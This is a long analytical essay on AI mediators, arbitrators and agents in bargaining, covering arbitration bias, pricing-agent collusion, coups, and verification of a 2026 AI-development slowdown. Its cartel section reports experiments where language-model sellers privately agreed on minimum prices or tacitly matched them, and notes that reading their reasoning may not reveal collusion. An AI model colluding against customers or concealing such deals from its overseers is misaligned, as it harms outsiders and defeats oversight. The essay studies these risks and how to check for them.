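Leaving an arbitrator is harder than leaving a delegate, because both sides have to use the same arbitrator. As more businesses name a service in their contracts, customers find it harder to avoid, which is a network effect even if delegates have none. The stronger party also usually writes the arbitration clause. Egan and colleagues note that virtually all American brokerage contracts require arbitration, so an investor who dislikes it has almost no other brokers to choose from.

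Users also have to notice that they are losing. People with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice, and a customer who has one dispute every few years could never detect an average loss of $20. Krier's argument therefore holds only if somebody tests many agents on the same tasks and publishes the results. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for such benchmarks, but think consumers will be right to worry that developers will game them.

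### What the safeguards miss

Published swap tests take few resources to run and would catch an arbitrator that favours a particular company or writing style. They would miss rules that favour one role, such as the seven-day deadline. They could also miss a bias that appears only when a certain company is named or when more than $1 million is at stake. Testers can reduce this problem by using real names and realistic sums, but they would be very unlikely to find by chance a secret phrase that triggers the bias.

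If the developer publishes the model itself, anyone can run these tests without the operator's permission. But the operator might add private instructions or run a different version. An open model also makes it easier to rehearse manipulative arguments in private, as attackers can with AI delegates.

Proof of which model ran would expose a secret substitution. Besides the sealed processors that could protect a mediator's interviews, Forethought suggests exploring ways to show exactly what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties. The proof would have to cover the instructions as well as the model. Even then, it would not rule out the seven-day rule or an operator with a reason to favour tilers.

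Klerman would let trademark owners and domain holders strike an equal number of providers, so that neutral ones got the most work. The brokerage cases suggest that this fails when one side knows much less than the other, and many domain holders never respond to the complaint. Egan and colleagues estimate that giving both sides more strikes would lower customers' awards substantially. Random selection protects uninformed customers better, but somebody still has to decide which arbitrators are in the pool. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from different developers, which would reduce the effect of any one developer's bias but not of mistakes that all the models share.

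An arbitrator who earns the same fee whoever wins still has an incentive to favour a party that decides who gets the next case. Egan and colleagues estimate that doubling brokerage arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because being chosen would be worth more to them. A fixed budget that doesn't depend on how many cases the service attracts would remove this incentive and, combined with random selection, is probably the best protection against favouring frequent users. It would not protect against an owner with a stake in the result, and it would give the service less reason to work quickly.

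Krier proposes public funding for people who can't afford a good agent, through vouchers or a system like public defenders. This would give a homeowner a better advocate, but the case would still go to the arbitrator named in the tiler's contract. A publicly run arbitrator would have less reason to please tilers, although it would be a poor choice for disputes with the government that funds it.

An appeal to a court can correct fraud or a secret instruction if the loser finds out about it. It is much less useful against a two-point bias, because each decision may look reasonable by itself. To detect the bias, someone has to examine thousands of decisions together, and usually only the operator, its largest customers or a public official has the records. The Forum left consumer arbitration after an attorney general sued it, not because debtors won appeals. California already required arbitration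 providers to publish their results, but the House Oversight Committee's majority staff found that the Forum had left out thousands of cases.

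## Cartels, coups and other coalitions that harm outsiders

A mediator that treats all parties fairly can still help them harm outsiders. If five firms want to raise their prices together, a neutral mediator will look for terms that suit all five, at their customers' expense.

A harmful coalition is one whose members gain less than outsiders lose. Suppose five firms would gain $50 in total by fixing prices, and their 1,000 customers would lose $100 in total. The customers lose more than the firms gain because some of them stop buying at the higher price, and the firms don't gain what those customers lose. If all 1,005 could bargain without transaction costs, the cartel would never form, since the customers would pay up to $100 to prevent it and the firms would accept anything over $50. But the Coase theorem applies only when everyone affected takes part. When the five firms bargain alone,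 the cartel is the best deal available to them, and better negotiators help them reach it sooner.

### Small groups organise first

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. As a rough illustration, suppose every pair of members has to reach its own deal at a cost of $1. Five firms make 10 pairs, so they can form a cartel for $10, while 1,000 customers make 499,500 pairs and would have to spend $499,500 to save $100.

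| Cost of each deal | Cost of forming the cartel | Cost of organising the customers | Who can organise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | $4,995,000 | Nobody |
| $1 | $10 | $499,500 | The firms |
| $0.01 | $0.10 | $4,995 | The firms |
| $0.0001 | $0.001 | $49.95 | Both |

The customers' coalition becomes worthwhile only when a deal costs about a hundredth of a cent. At that price, the customers spend about $50 on organising and have about $50 left, just enough to pay the firms to give up the cartel. The cartel becomes worthwhile once a deal costs less than $5. Between those two prices, which differ by a factor of about 50,000, cheaper deals help only the cartel.

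Real customers would not negotiate in pairs. If everyone deals with one organiser, such as a consumer group or an AI system, the customers need 1,000 deals and the firms need five. The customers can organise and still pay off the firms once a deal costs less than 5 cents, and the firms can organise once it costs less than $10. The gap between these two thresholds shrinks to a factor of 200. A tool that can talk to thousands of people at once is therefore much better for large groups than one that helps two people haggle.

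The customers also have a free-rider problem. Each has only 10 cents at stake, and organising in pairs costs each of them 5 cents even at the lowest price in the table. A customer who stays out saves the 5 cents, and one person in a thousand hardly affects whether the coalition succeeds. Each firm has $10 at stake and knows that the cartel may fail without it.

Cartels are hard to sustain because any member can quietly cut its price and take the others' customers, and no court will enforce a promise to overcharge people. Firms in a cartel face the same problem as firms that agree to limit a race, since all of them gain if everyone complies but each gains more by cheating. AI tools that help careful firms check on one another would therefore also help price-fixers do so.

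Giving customers a legal right to compensation is usually better than waiting for them to organise. Suppose firms gain $50 from an agreement that costs their customers $100. If the firms had to compensate the customers in full, the agreement would lose them money, and nobody would need to bargain to prevent it.

### Pricing agents that avoid competing

Firms can sometimes keep prices high without making a deal. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs that learned what to charge by trial and error could settle on prices above the competitive level (cited in Keppo, Li and colleagues, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2026). Such programs often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Fish and colleagues later found that agents built on large language models, the technology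 behind chatbots, also kept prices high under a variety of instructions.

In August 2026 Anthropic described a game in which three to eight agents sold the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they could not communicate directly, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic gave no figures for how often this happened or how far prices rose, so the experiment gives little indication of what customers would lose.

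Keppo and colleagues measured prices, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. These agents could collude only by watching the market, not by talking.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents that want profit immediately | About 0% |
| One patient agent and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
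| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Five firms would therefore have struggled to form a cartel just by watching prices. A private channel might make it easier, since Anthropic's agents made explicit deals almost at once. However, the two experiments used different models and markets. If private channels do help, AI negotiation tools would be most useful to groups of firms slightly too large to form a cartel without them.

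Variety in how sellers set prices seems to protect customers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with an older trial-and-error program, prices stayed within 2–8% of the competitive level. They also cite field evidence that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where every local competitor used one. But pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not help, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed.

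The way a firm sets up its agent can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller wins every sale, which usually pushes prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of prices, including their rivals', and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary and only occasionally revised their plans moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

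Similar instructions can also produce different results. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* let three sellers send each other messages over ten rounds. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at least 50% above cost. One of five runs was collusive with basic instructions, none were when the instructions also recommended long-term thinking, and three were when the sellers were given a patient personality as well. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance.

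A firm or regulator also cannot rely solely on reading what the agents write as they reason. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reached this conclusion after testing nine models.

Agents can also form alliances against a rival. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents A, B and C queued for 20 hours of cheap computing time. All three could have finished the first stage of their jobs by taking turns, but an agent that completed a stage could move another to the front of the queue. When this was free, A and C tended to favour each other until they had used all the cheap hours, and B never got a turn it could afford. When each favour carried a transaction cost of $80, the alliance was only temporary and fewer runs ended with an agent shut out.

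### Pricing software and the law

American competition law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but two petrol stations can legally keep their prices similar by watching each other's signs. To win a case about shared pricing software, customers generally have to show that the firms using it had an agreement with each other, not just with the software company.

The best-known dispute concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied on private information from competing landlords and included features that limited rent cuts. According to ProPublica, prosecutors claimed that one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software.

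Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement included no fine or admission of wrongdoing, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *DOJ Settles Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims With Landlord Tech Company RealPage* (2025). Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million for renters who separately sued RealPage and large landlords. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026)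 reports that several states are still pursuing their own case against RealPage and three landlords.

RealPage's alleged role is uncomfortably close to that of a confidential mediator, which takes private information from both sides, shares it with neither and proposes a price. Such a mediator is useful to a factory and a laundry, which have something to trade. But two landlords are supposed to compete for the same tenants, and keeping their data secret from each other doesn't protect those tenants if the software uses both landlords' data to recommend higher rents.

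Courts have disagreed about similar software for hotels. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels. The guests allege that the hotels sent current, private prices and occupancy figures to a shared program and, 90% of the time, charged the rate it recommended. The judges observed that poor communication and the difficulty of ensuring compliance may once have hindered collusion, and that algorithms can now overcome both. The ruling does not decide whether the hotels colluded.

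Less than a year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) sees a common principle emerging in which courts tend to let a case continue if customers allege that the software pooled competitors' private data. Without that allegation, courts tend to dismiss the claim that competitors had an agreement.

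When Anthropic's agents matched public prices, they did not pool private data or make an explicit agreement. A firm whose agent did the same would probably not break American competition law, even if its customers paid as much as they would under a cartel.

Agents that agree on minimum prices in a private channel raise a different problem, because their owners may not know about the agreement. In the speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, who leads the Justice Department's criminal antitrust work, argues that guilt depends on whether people knowingly used a system to do what they couldn't lawfully do directly. A manager who told an agent to maximise profit and never read its messages might not be guilty under that test, though Glad also warns that "The model did it" is no excuse. Criminal law on pricing algorithms has not yet been tested in court, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals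 criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*.

New laws could close some of these gaps, but courts may block them. A federal court has blocked part of New York's law on rent-setting algorithms on constitutional grounds, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports.

### Coups and organised crime

Someone planning a coup has to ask other people for help, and any of them might report the plot. If each person approached has a 5% chance of doing so, a plot that needs ten people has a 60% chance of staying secret, and one that needs thirty has a 21% chance. Mistrust therefore protects the public best against plots that need many people. An AI intermediary that could keep secrets might weaken this protection by letting people find others who share their aims without exposing themselves. If it cut the risk from each person to 1%, the thirty-person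 plot would have a 74% chance of staying secret.

Criminals and plotters also have no courts to enforce their agreements. A smuggler can't sue a partner who keeps the money. Dealing only with relatives and old friends reduces the risk of being cheated but limits how far the business can grow. Confidential arbitration and automated escrow could let criminals, as well as honest businesses, trade with strangers.

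Smart contracts have the same limits for criminals as for anyone else. A program can hold a smuggler's payment, but not the government post that a coup leader has promised to a general. The general knows that the leader can break the promise once in power. These tools would therefore probably help crimes that involve regular payments more than they would help coups. The greater danger with coups is that the tools would make recruitment safer for plotters. These conclusions are based on incentives, not on cases in which anyone has used AI this way.

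Forethought also warns that automated enforcement could remove some of people's reason to behave decently, because they would rely less on each other's goodwill. A trader with a bad character but enough money in escrow would be as safe to deal with as anyone else.

Secret coordination can also serve good causes. Forethought points out that small cliques often find it easier to act on their shared interests, and that tyrants have tried to stop everyone else from forming networks. People living under a dictatorship fear informers, as do people plotting to create one, so an intermediary can't distinguish the two groups by their desire for secrecy alone.

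### Protecting outsiders

AI mediators could be designed to refuse to arrange illegal deals, but the evidence on whether such restrictions work is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, while Huang and colleagues found that warnings were often not enough when exploiting others was still advantageous. Refusals also can't stop people who run their own model without the safeguard.

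Some useful agreements resemble cartels, so a mediator that refuses too readily would block them. Krier's fifty homeowners, who name a joint price to a developer, look like a cartel of sellers. Two AI companies that agree to slow down dangerous research are competitors agreeing to produce less. To judge such deals, the mediator has to estimate what outsiders gain or lose, which the parties have an incentive to misrepresent.

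A register could leave that judgement to a public authority. Competitors would file their agreements, and licensed AI arbitrators and escrow services would refuse to enforce unregistered ones. Secret cartels would then have no better enforcement than they have today. But some cartels need no outside enforcement, because members can punish a cheat by cutting their own prices. A fully public register could even help these cartels, as the public listings helped Anthropic's agents. The one-year delay in the RealPage settlement suggests a compromise: the authority could see the terms immediately and rivals much later.

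Outsiders also need standing, the right to bring a case when an agreement harms them. The renters sued RealPage as a group, with a few lawyers acting for everyone. This avoids most of the free-rider problem because individual renters don't have to organise or pay in advance. In the cartel example, the firms gain $50 and would owe their customers $100 if they lost in court, so price-fixing would still be profitable unless the customers won more than half the time. American law lets victims of price-fixing claim triple damages, which lowers that threshold to one in six. AI delegates could raise the chance of success by watching prices for thousands of customers and flagging suspicious patterns. But compensation wouldn't protect anyone from a coup, because the people who owed it would control the courts.

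Limits on secrecy could make harmful coalitions easier to discover. Glad argues that moving collusion into software helps investigators because every bid and every question to an AI model can leave a record. Engineers and sales staff may also know about a scheme that only a few executives would have known about before. One of them might report it for a reward, like the informant who earned $1 million in a case about online car auctions.

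Confidential AI tools could reverse this advantage. If auditors and mediators delete what they have seen, as in Forethought's design for auditing, they would protect a laundry owner's reservation price but also destroy evidence of a cartel. And if agents handle the whole arrangement, fewer employees will know enough to report it.

Forethought recognises a conflict over data access in its design for AI matchmakers, which would introduce people with compatible aims. Companies and governments can use the data for surveillance if too much of it is visible, but hiding it from everyone lets criminals find each other safely. Forethought suggests filtering who sees what, but is unsure how best to do it.

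A service could delete the negotiation interviews but keep the signed terms, sealed unless a judge ordered their release. Most businesses need to hide their reservation prices, but fewer need to hide from a court whom they made a deal with and what it says. This arrangement would suit the laundry and the factory, but it would be dangerous for dissidents whose government controls the judges, because they need to keep their list of members secret.

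Forethought thinks speeding up some versions of these tools would be good on balance, partly because they could help the rest of society coordinate against cartels and coups. It sees little potential for misuse in some cases, such as open group discussions and widely available tools for finding loopholes in an organisation's rules. It also calls the overall question open and asks for more analysis.

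The cartel example partly supports this qualified view, because coordination does eventually help the customers once it becomes easy enough. But the firms benefit much earlier, and Forethought itself expects that wealthy users may get the tools before whole societies do. Developers who want to protect outsiders should therefore start with tools for consumer groups, group lawsuits and regulators, since a group as small as five firms can already coordinate by meeting in person.

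## Binding rivals in a race: AI companies, states and those who do not sign

The heads of rival AI companies or nuclear powers can easily meet in person, so if they keep racing, the effort of negotiating is probably not the main reason.

### Why rivals fight over what they could divide

The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War causes losses on both sides, so some settlement should usually exist that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states claim territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and would suffer losses worth 10 whether it won or not. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each on average, and both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. Fearon gives three reasons why they might fight anyway.

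Each state may know things about its own strength that the other does not. If both believe they have a 75% chance of winning, each expects 65 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Talking may not help, because a weak state would also claim to be strong.

The states may also face a commitment problem. Suppose a new weapon will raise one state's chance of winning to 90% next year. That state can promise an even split now, but next year it will expect 80 from a war and can demand at least that much. Its rival would then get at most 20, so the rival does better to fight now for 40. This can happen even if both states know all the facts.

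Finally, some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since states can usually add a payment or a concession on something else. They could also draw lots, which would be worth 50 to each on average. But the loser of the draw would get nothing, and could still choose to fight, which is worth 40 on average, so the commitment problem returns.

| Obstacle | Mediator | Contract | Arbitrator |
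|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Can look for a deal without revealing secrets, but can't guarantee honesty | Can make payments depend on facts that emerge later | Helps little before there is a deal |
| Commitment problem | Helps little | Works if someone can seize a deposit or punish a breach | Can rule that a party broke the deal, but someone else must punish it |
| Indivisible stakes | Can suggest a side payment or a lottery | Must hold the loser to the result | Can run the draw |

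All three obstacles could arise in a race to build advanced AI. Companies hide their progress, the lead can change within months, and the winner might take nearly everything. Shifting power between rivals is the hardest of these for AI tools to fix. A deal could remove this obstacle if the leader shared its best models with its rival, but the leader would then give up its lead.

### Promises by whoever holds power

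Acemoglu examines the problem of a ruler's promises in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). Suppose a ruler takes 30 a year from an economy that produces 100. Reforms would raise production to 150 but remove the ruler from power. The citizens could offer 40 a year for the ruler's retirement and keep 110 instead of 70, so everyone would gain. But once the ruler steps down, the citizens have no reason to keep paying. If the ruler stays in power and promises not to seize the new wealth, nobody can enforce that promise either. So the country stays poor even if negotiation costs nothing.

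A company or state that won a race to vastly superior AI might be in the ruler's position. Even if it had signed a contract to share the gains, it might be able to ignore the courts. An agreement therefore has to take effect while the parties can still hurt one another, and stop any of them from getting too far ahead. A government can impose such limits on companies as long as it remains stronger than they are, but two rival states have no authority above them to do the same.

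### The attempted slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In their view, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the 1,224 signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down immediately.

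Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and for their governments then to seek a deal with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon expressed support. Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that OpenAI had begun cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind several weeks earlier, as its policy chief confirmed.

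These rivals easily found each other and agreed on a direction, but agreeing on terms is harder. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. A mediator could look for a compromise, but this disagreement is mostly about how dangerous AI is, and both sides have already published their views.

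Legal risk is a separate obstacle. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and describes the alleged deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

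The companies' chances of getting an exemption look poor. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

A full antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but wanted guidance from regulators, such as letters from the Justice Department saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert doubted that the law allows regulators to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room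 for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

A confidential AI mediator could increase the legal risk, because private talks that end in precise limits look more like a cartel than public essays do. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask for regulation. It would therefore be safer for a government body to receive the companies' offers and impose the limit itself.

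Some parties are also missing. Stan names only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as working with OpenAI. Amodei treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate step, to attempt as far as possible, and recognises that verifying their compliance would be difficult.

China's absence matters most for a long slowdown. Lifland argues that the US lead is much shorter than the time needed, so the two countries would probably have to cooperate. A shorter slowdown in the United States alone might still work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

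### A conditional pause, step by step

A conditional pause would let each company offer to stop if enough others did, without having to stop first. Suppose a regulator proposes a six-month pause on new training runs above a certain size. Each of five companies privately tells an AI mediator how many others would have to join before it would agree.

| Company | Number of others it requires |
|---|---|
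| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 3 |
| E | Will not pause |

The mediator looks for the largest group whose conditions are all met. Here that group is A, B, C and D, since each has three partners. The pause begins for those four, or for all five if the regulator uses their support to justify a general rule.

If D had required four others, the deal would have collapsed. Without D, C would have had only two partners, and without C, A and B would have had only one each. D might make this demand honestly, or to put pressure on E. The mediator would not reveal who had blocked the deal.

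Secrecy protects a company that fears investors or rivals will see its willingness to pause as weakness, but it is less useful when chief executives have already publicly called for a slowdown. The trigger helps more, because it turns a general wish to slow down into a specific offer that binds the company only if enough others join.

Once the pause begins, each company declares its data centres and chips, and inspectors check these declarations and the records of how the chips have been used. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, could look for secret projects. Amodei calls embedding them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

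Finally, the agreement needs penalties. In a race for an enormous prize, no company could deposit a bond large enough to deter cheating. But if a company cheated, a government could withdraw its licence to train large models, chip suppliers could stop selling to it, and the other companies could resume training.

The threat to resume works only if inspectors detect cheating quickly. If they find a secret training run within 30 days, the cheat gains about a month. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A month's lead would be valuable but probably not decisive, unless the cheat's AI systems were already making rapid progress in building their successors.

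### What inspectors can and cannot check

Large training runs are easier to check than most software because they need so much hardware. Suppose the pause bans runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion calculations a second would do about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a cheat would need roughly 32,000 such chips to finish a banned run in that time. A facility of that size needs a lot of electricity and cooling, which satellite images and power records can help reveal.

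Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how to check what known chips are doing. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the AI model they were working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could test whether those records accounted for the snapshots. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

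*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) finds that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) imagines the two countries combining several methods after a "warning shot". If they started building the technology only then, they might have to rely on satellites and informers until it was ready.

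Ideas are much harder to inspect. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 32,000 chips would need only about 3,600 two years later. Inspectors could then correctly report that nobody had crossed the limit while companies built models as dangerous as those it was meant to prevent. Lowering the limit would help, but inspectors would have to watch many more ordinary data centres.

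Telling permitted work from forbidden work can also be difficult. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and run AI researchers in the afternoon. Inspectors could measure how much computing each task used, but they would need access to sensitive records to know what the task was for. A confidential AI auditor could help if both sides trusted it and the records were genuine.

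### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

No court can force states to keep a treaty, so staying in it has to be in each member's interest. The economist Scott Barrett examined this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In a simple version of the argument, ten countries decide whether to pause AI development. A country that pauses loses 10 but reduces a shared risk, which gives each of the ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all ten pause, each has a net gain of 20.

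Only a group of four is stable. Each member gains 2, and if one left, the other three would stop because they would lose money by continuing. In a group of five, a member that left would gain 12 instead of 5, because the other four would continue. Raising the benefit of each pause from 3 to 6 makes cooperation more valuable but shrinks the stable group to two. The countries then achieve 20% of the possible gain, down from 40%.

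A treaty that asks a lot of its members may have few of them, and it can attract more by asking less. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett explains that when a member leaves, the remaining countries often have to punish it by relaxing their own efforts, which hurts them too. They lose less by doing this when the treaty asks little of them, so their threat to punish is more believable.

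The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks broad but shallow. Executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it in September 2026. It recommends internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the companies already followed several of its recommendations, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

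Companies can also do more alone. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Competition therefore does not completely prevent restraint, though the effect of that restraint may be small. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Amodei has also proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

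The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a treaty can require major changes and still attract wide membership. It phased out most chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Countries that stayed out could not trade freely with members in these chemicals or in some products that contained them. A fund helped poorer countries pay for alternatives.

Trade restrictions would change the incentives in the ten-country example. A country that pauses loses 10 and gets back 3, so it is 7 better off staying out. If members could impose trade losses of more than 7 on every outsider, each country would do better to join. A few small economies couldn't do that, but a large group could, and once it formed, the remaining countries would have good reason to join. The protocol's drafters partly addressed the problem of starting such a group by delaying the protocol's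 entry into force until countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had joined.

An AI treaty could restrict sales of advanced chips in the same way, since only a few companies can make them. US export controls already limit what China can buy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports three chip bills that Amodei has endorsed. But Montreal's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join because they ended for any country that did. If China expects the export controls to continue no matter what it signs, it has a reason to make its own chips instead of joining.

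The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals, and a country did not gain power over others by emitting them. A state that gives up a lead in AI may have no substitute for that lead.

### Outsiders over centuries

Even a small group of outsiders can eventually undermine a pact that slows its members' growth. Suppose outsiders hold 1% of the world's resources and grow by 3% a year, while signatories hold 99% and grow by 2%. The ratio between them changes by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year, so the outsiders draw level after

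ln(99) / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 470 years.

The outsiders would hold less than 3% after one century and about 16% after three centuries, so the threat could look minor for a long time. A larger difference in growth rates would make it much more urgent. If AI let the outsiders grow by 30% a year, they would catch up in about 19 years.

Signatories would fall behind less during a short pause than under a permanent limit on growth. If they stopped growing for six months, outsiders growing at 3% a year would increase their resources by only about 1.5%. But six months might be long enough for outsiders to achieve a breakthrough that permanently raises their growth rate.

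If the limit is permanent, signatories have to include, restrain or outcompete the outsiders. Including them takes the fewest resources at the start. Signatories could give up about 1% of their own resources to double the wealth of outsiders who join. The outsiders would then be richer than if they had stayed out, but only for the first 71 years. After that they would do better to leave, so signatories would have to pay again or penalize leaving. Generous payments would also encourage others to stay out and wait for an offer.

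Payment would not persuade the kind of agent that Carlsmith calls a locust, which wants only to grow. Signatories could restrain it by denying it chips, energy or territory, if they had enough power and were willing to use it early. They could also try to outgrow it. For example, a pact might save its members so much wasteful arms spending that they grew faster despite its limits. Outsiders would then fall behind and have a reason to join.

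### Binding successors without freezing a mistake

A pact that has to last for centuries must also bind people who never agreed to it, because governments change, companies replace their leaders, and new AI systems take over from old ones. Ordinary treaties usually handle this by allowing members to leave. The United States, for example, withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A similar exit clause would weaken a pact between rivals in a race if six months were enough to win it.

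AI could make commitments much harder to escape. A system that controlled the chips could enforce today's limits long after everyone who wrote them had died. But the signatories might have chosen the wrong limits. Rules based on the size of training runs could become useless as methods improve, or block medical research that had become safe. The signatories' successors would also be bound by limits they had no chance to object to when they were set.

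The Montreal Protocol lets its members correct some mistakes without starting again. If they can't reach consensus, they can change the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members, and the change binds even those who voted against it. An AI treaty could use a similar rule for its limits on computing but make inspections harder to end. Members could then relax a limit that proved too strict and still detect anyone who used the change as cover for a race.

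Whether limits expire or continue by default also matters. If they expire unless every member renews them, each member can demand payment for its vote. If they continue unless every member agrees to end them, one member can keep a harmful rule in place. Letting a large majority change the limits avoids both problems, but small countries may fear that larger ones will rewrite the pact at their expense.

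A shared verifier might need to last only a few decades. Leskelä suggests that AI systems might need one mostly during an unstable early period, until they had made the most valuable commitments. Its founders could therefore require regular votes on whether to keep it. The votes would matter only if members could still switch the verifier off and none had become powerful enough to ignore the result.
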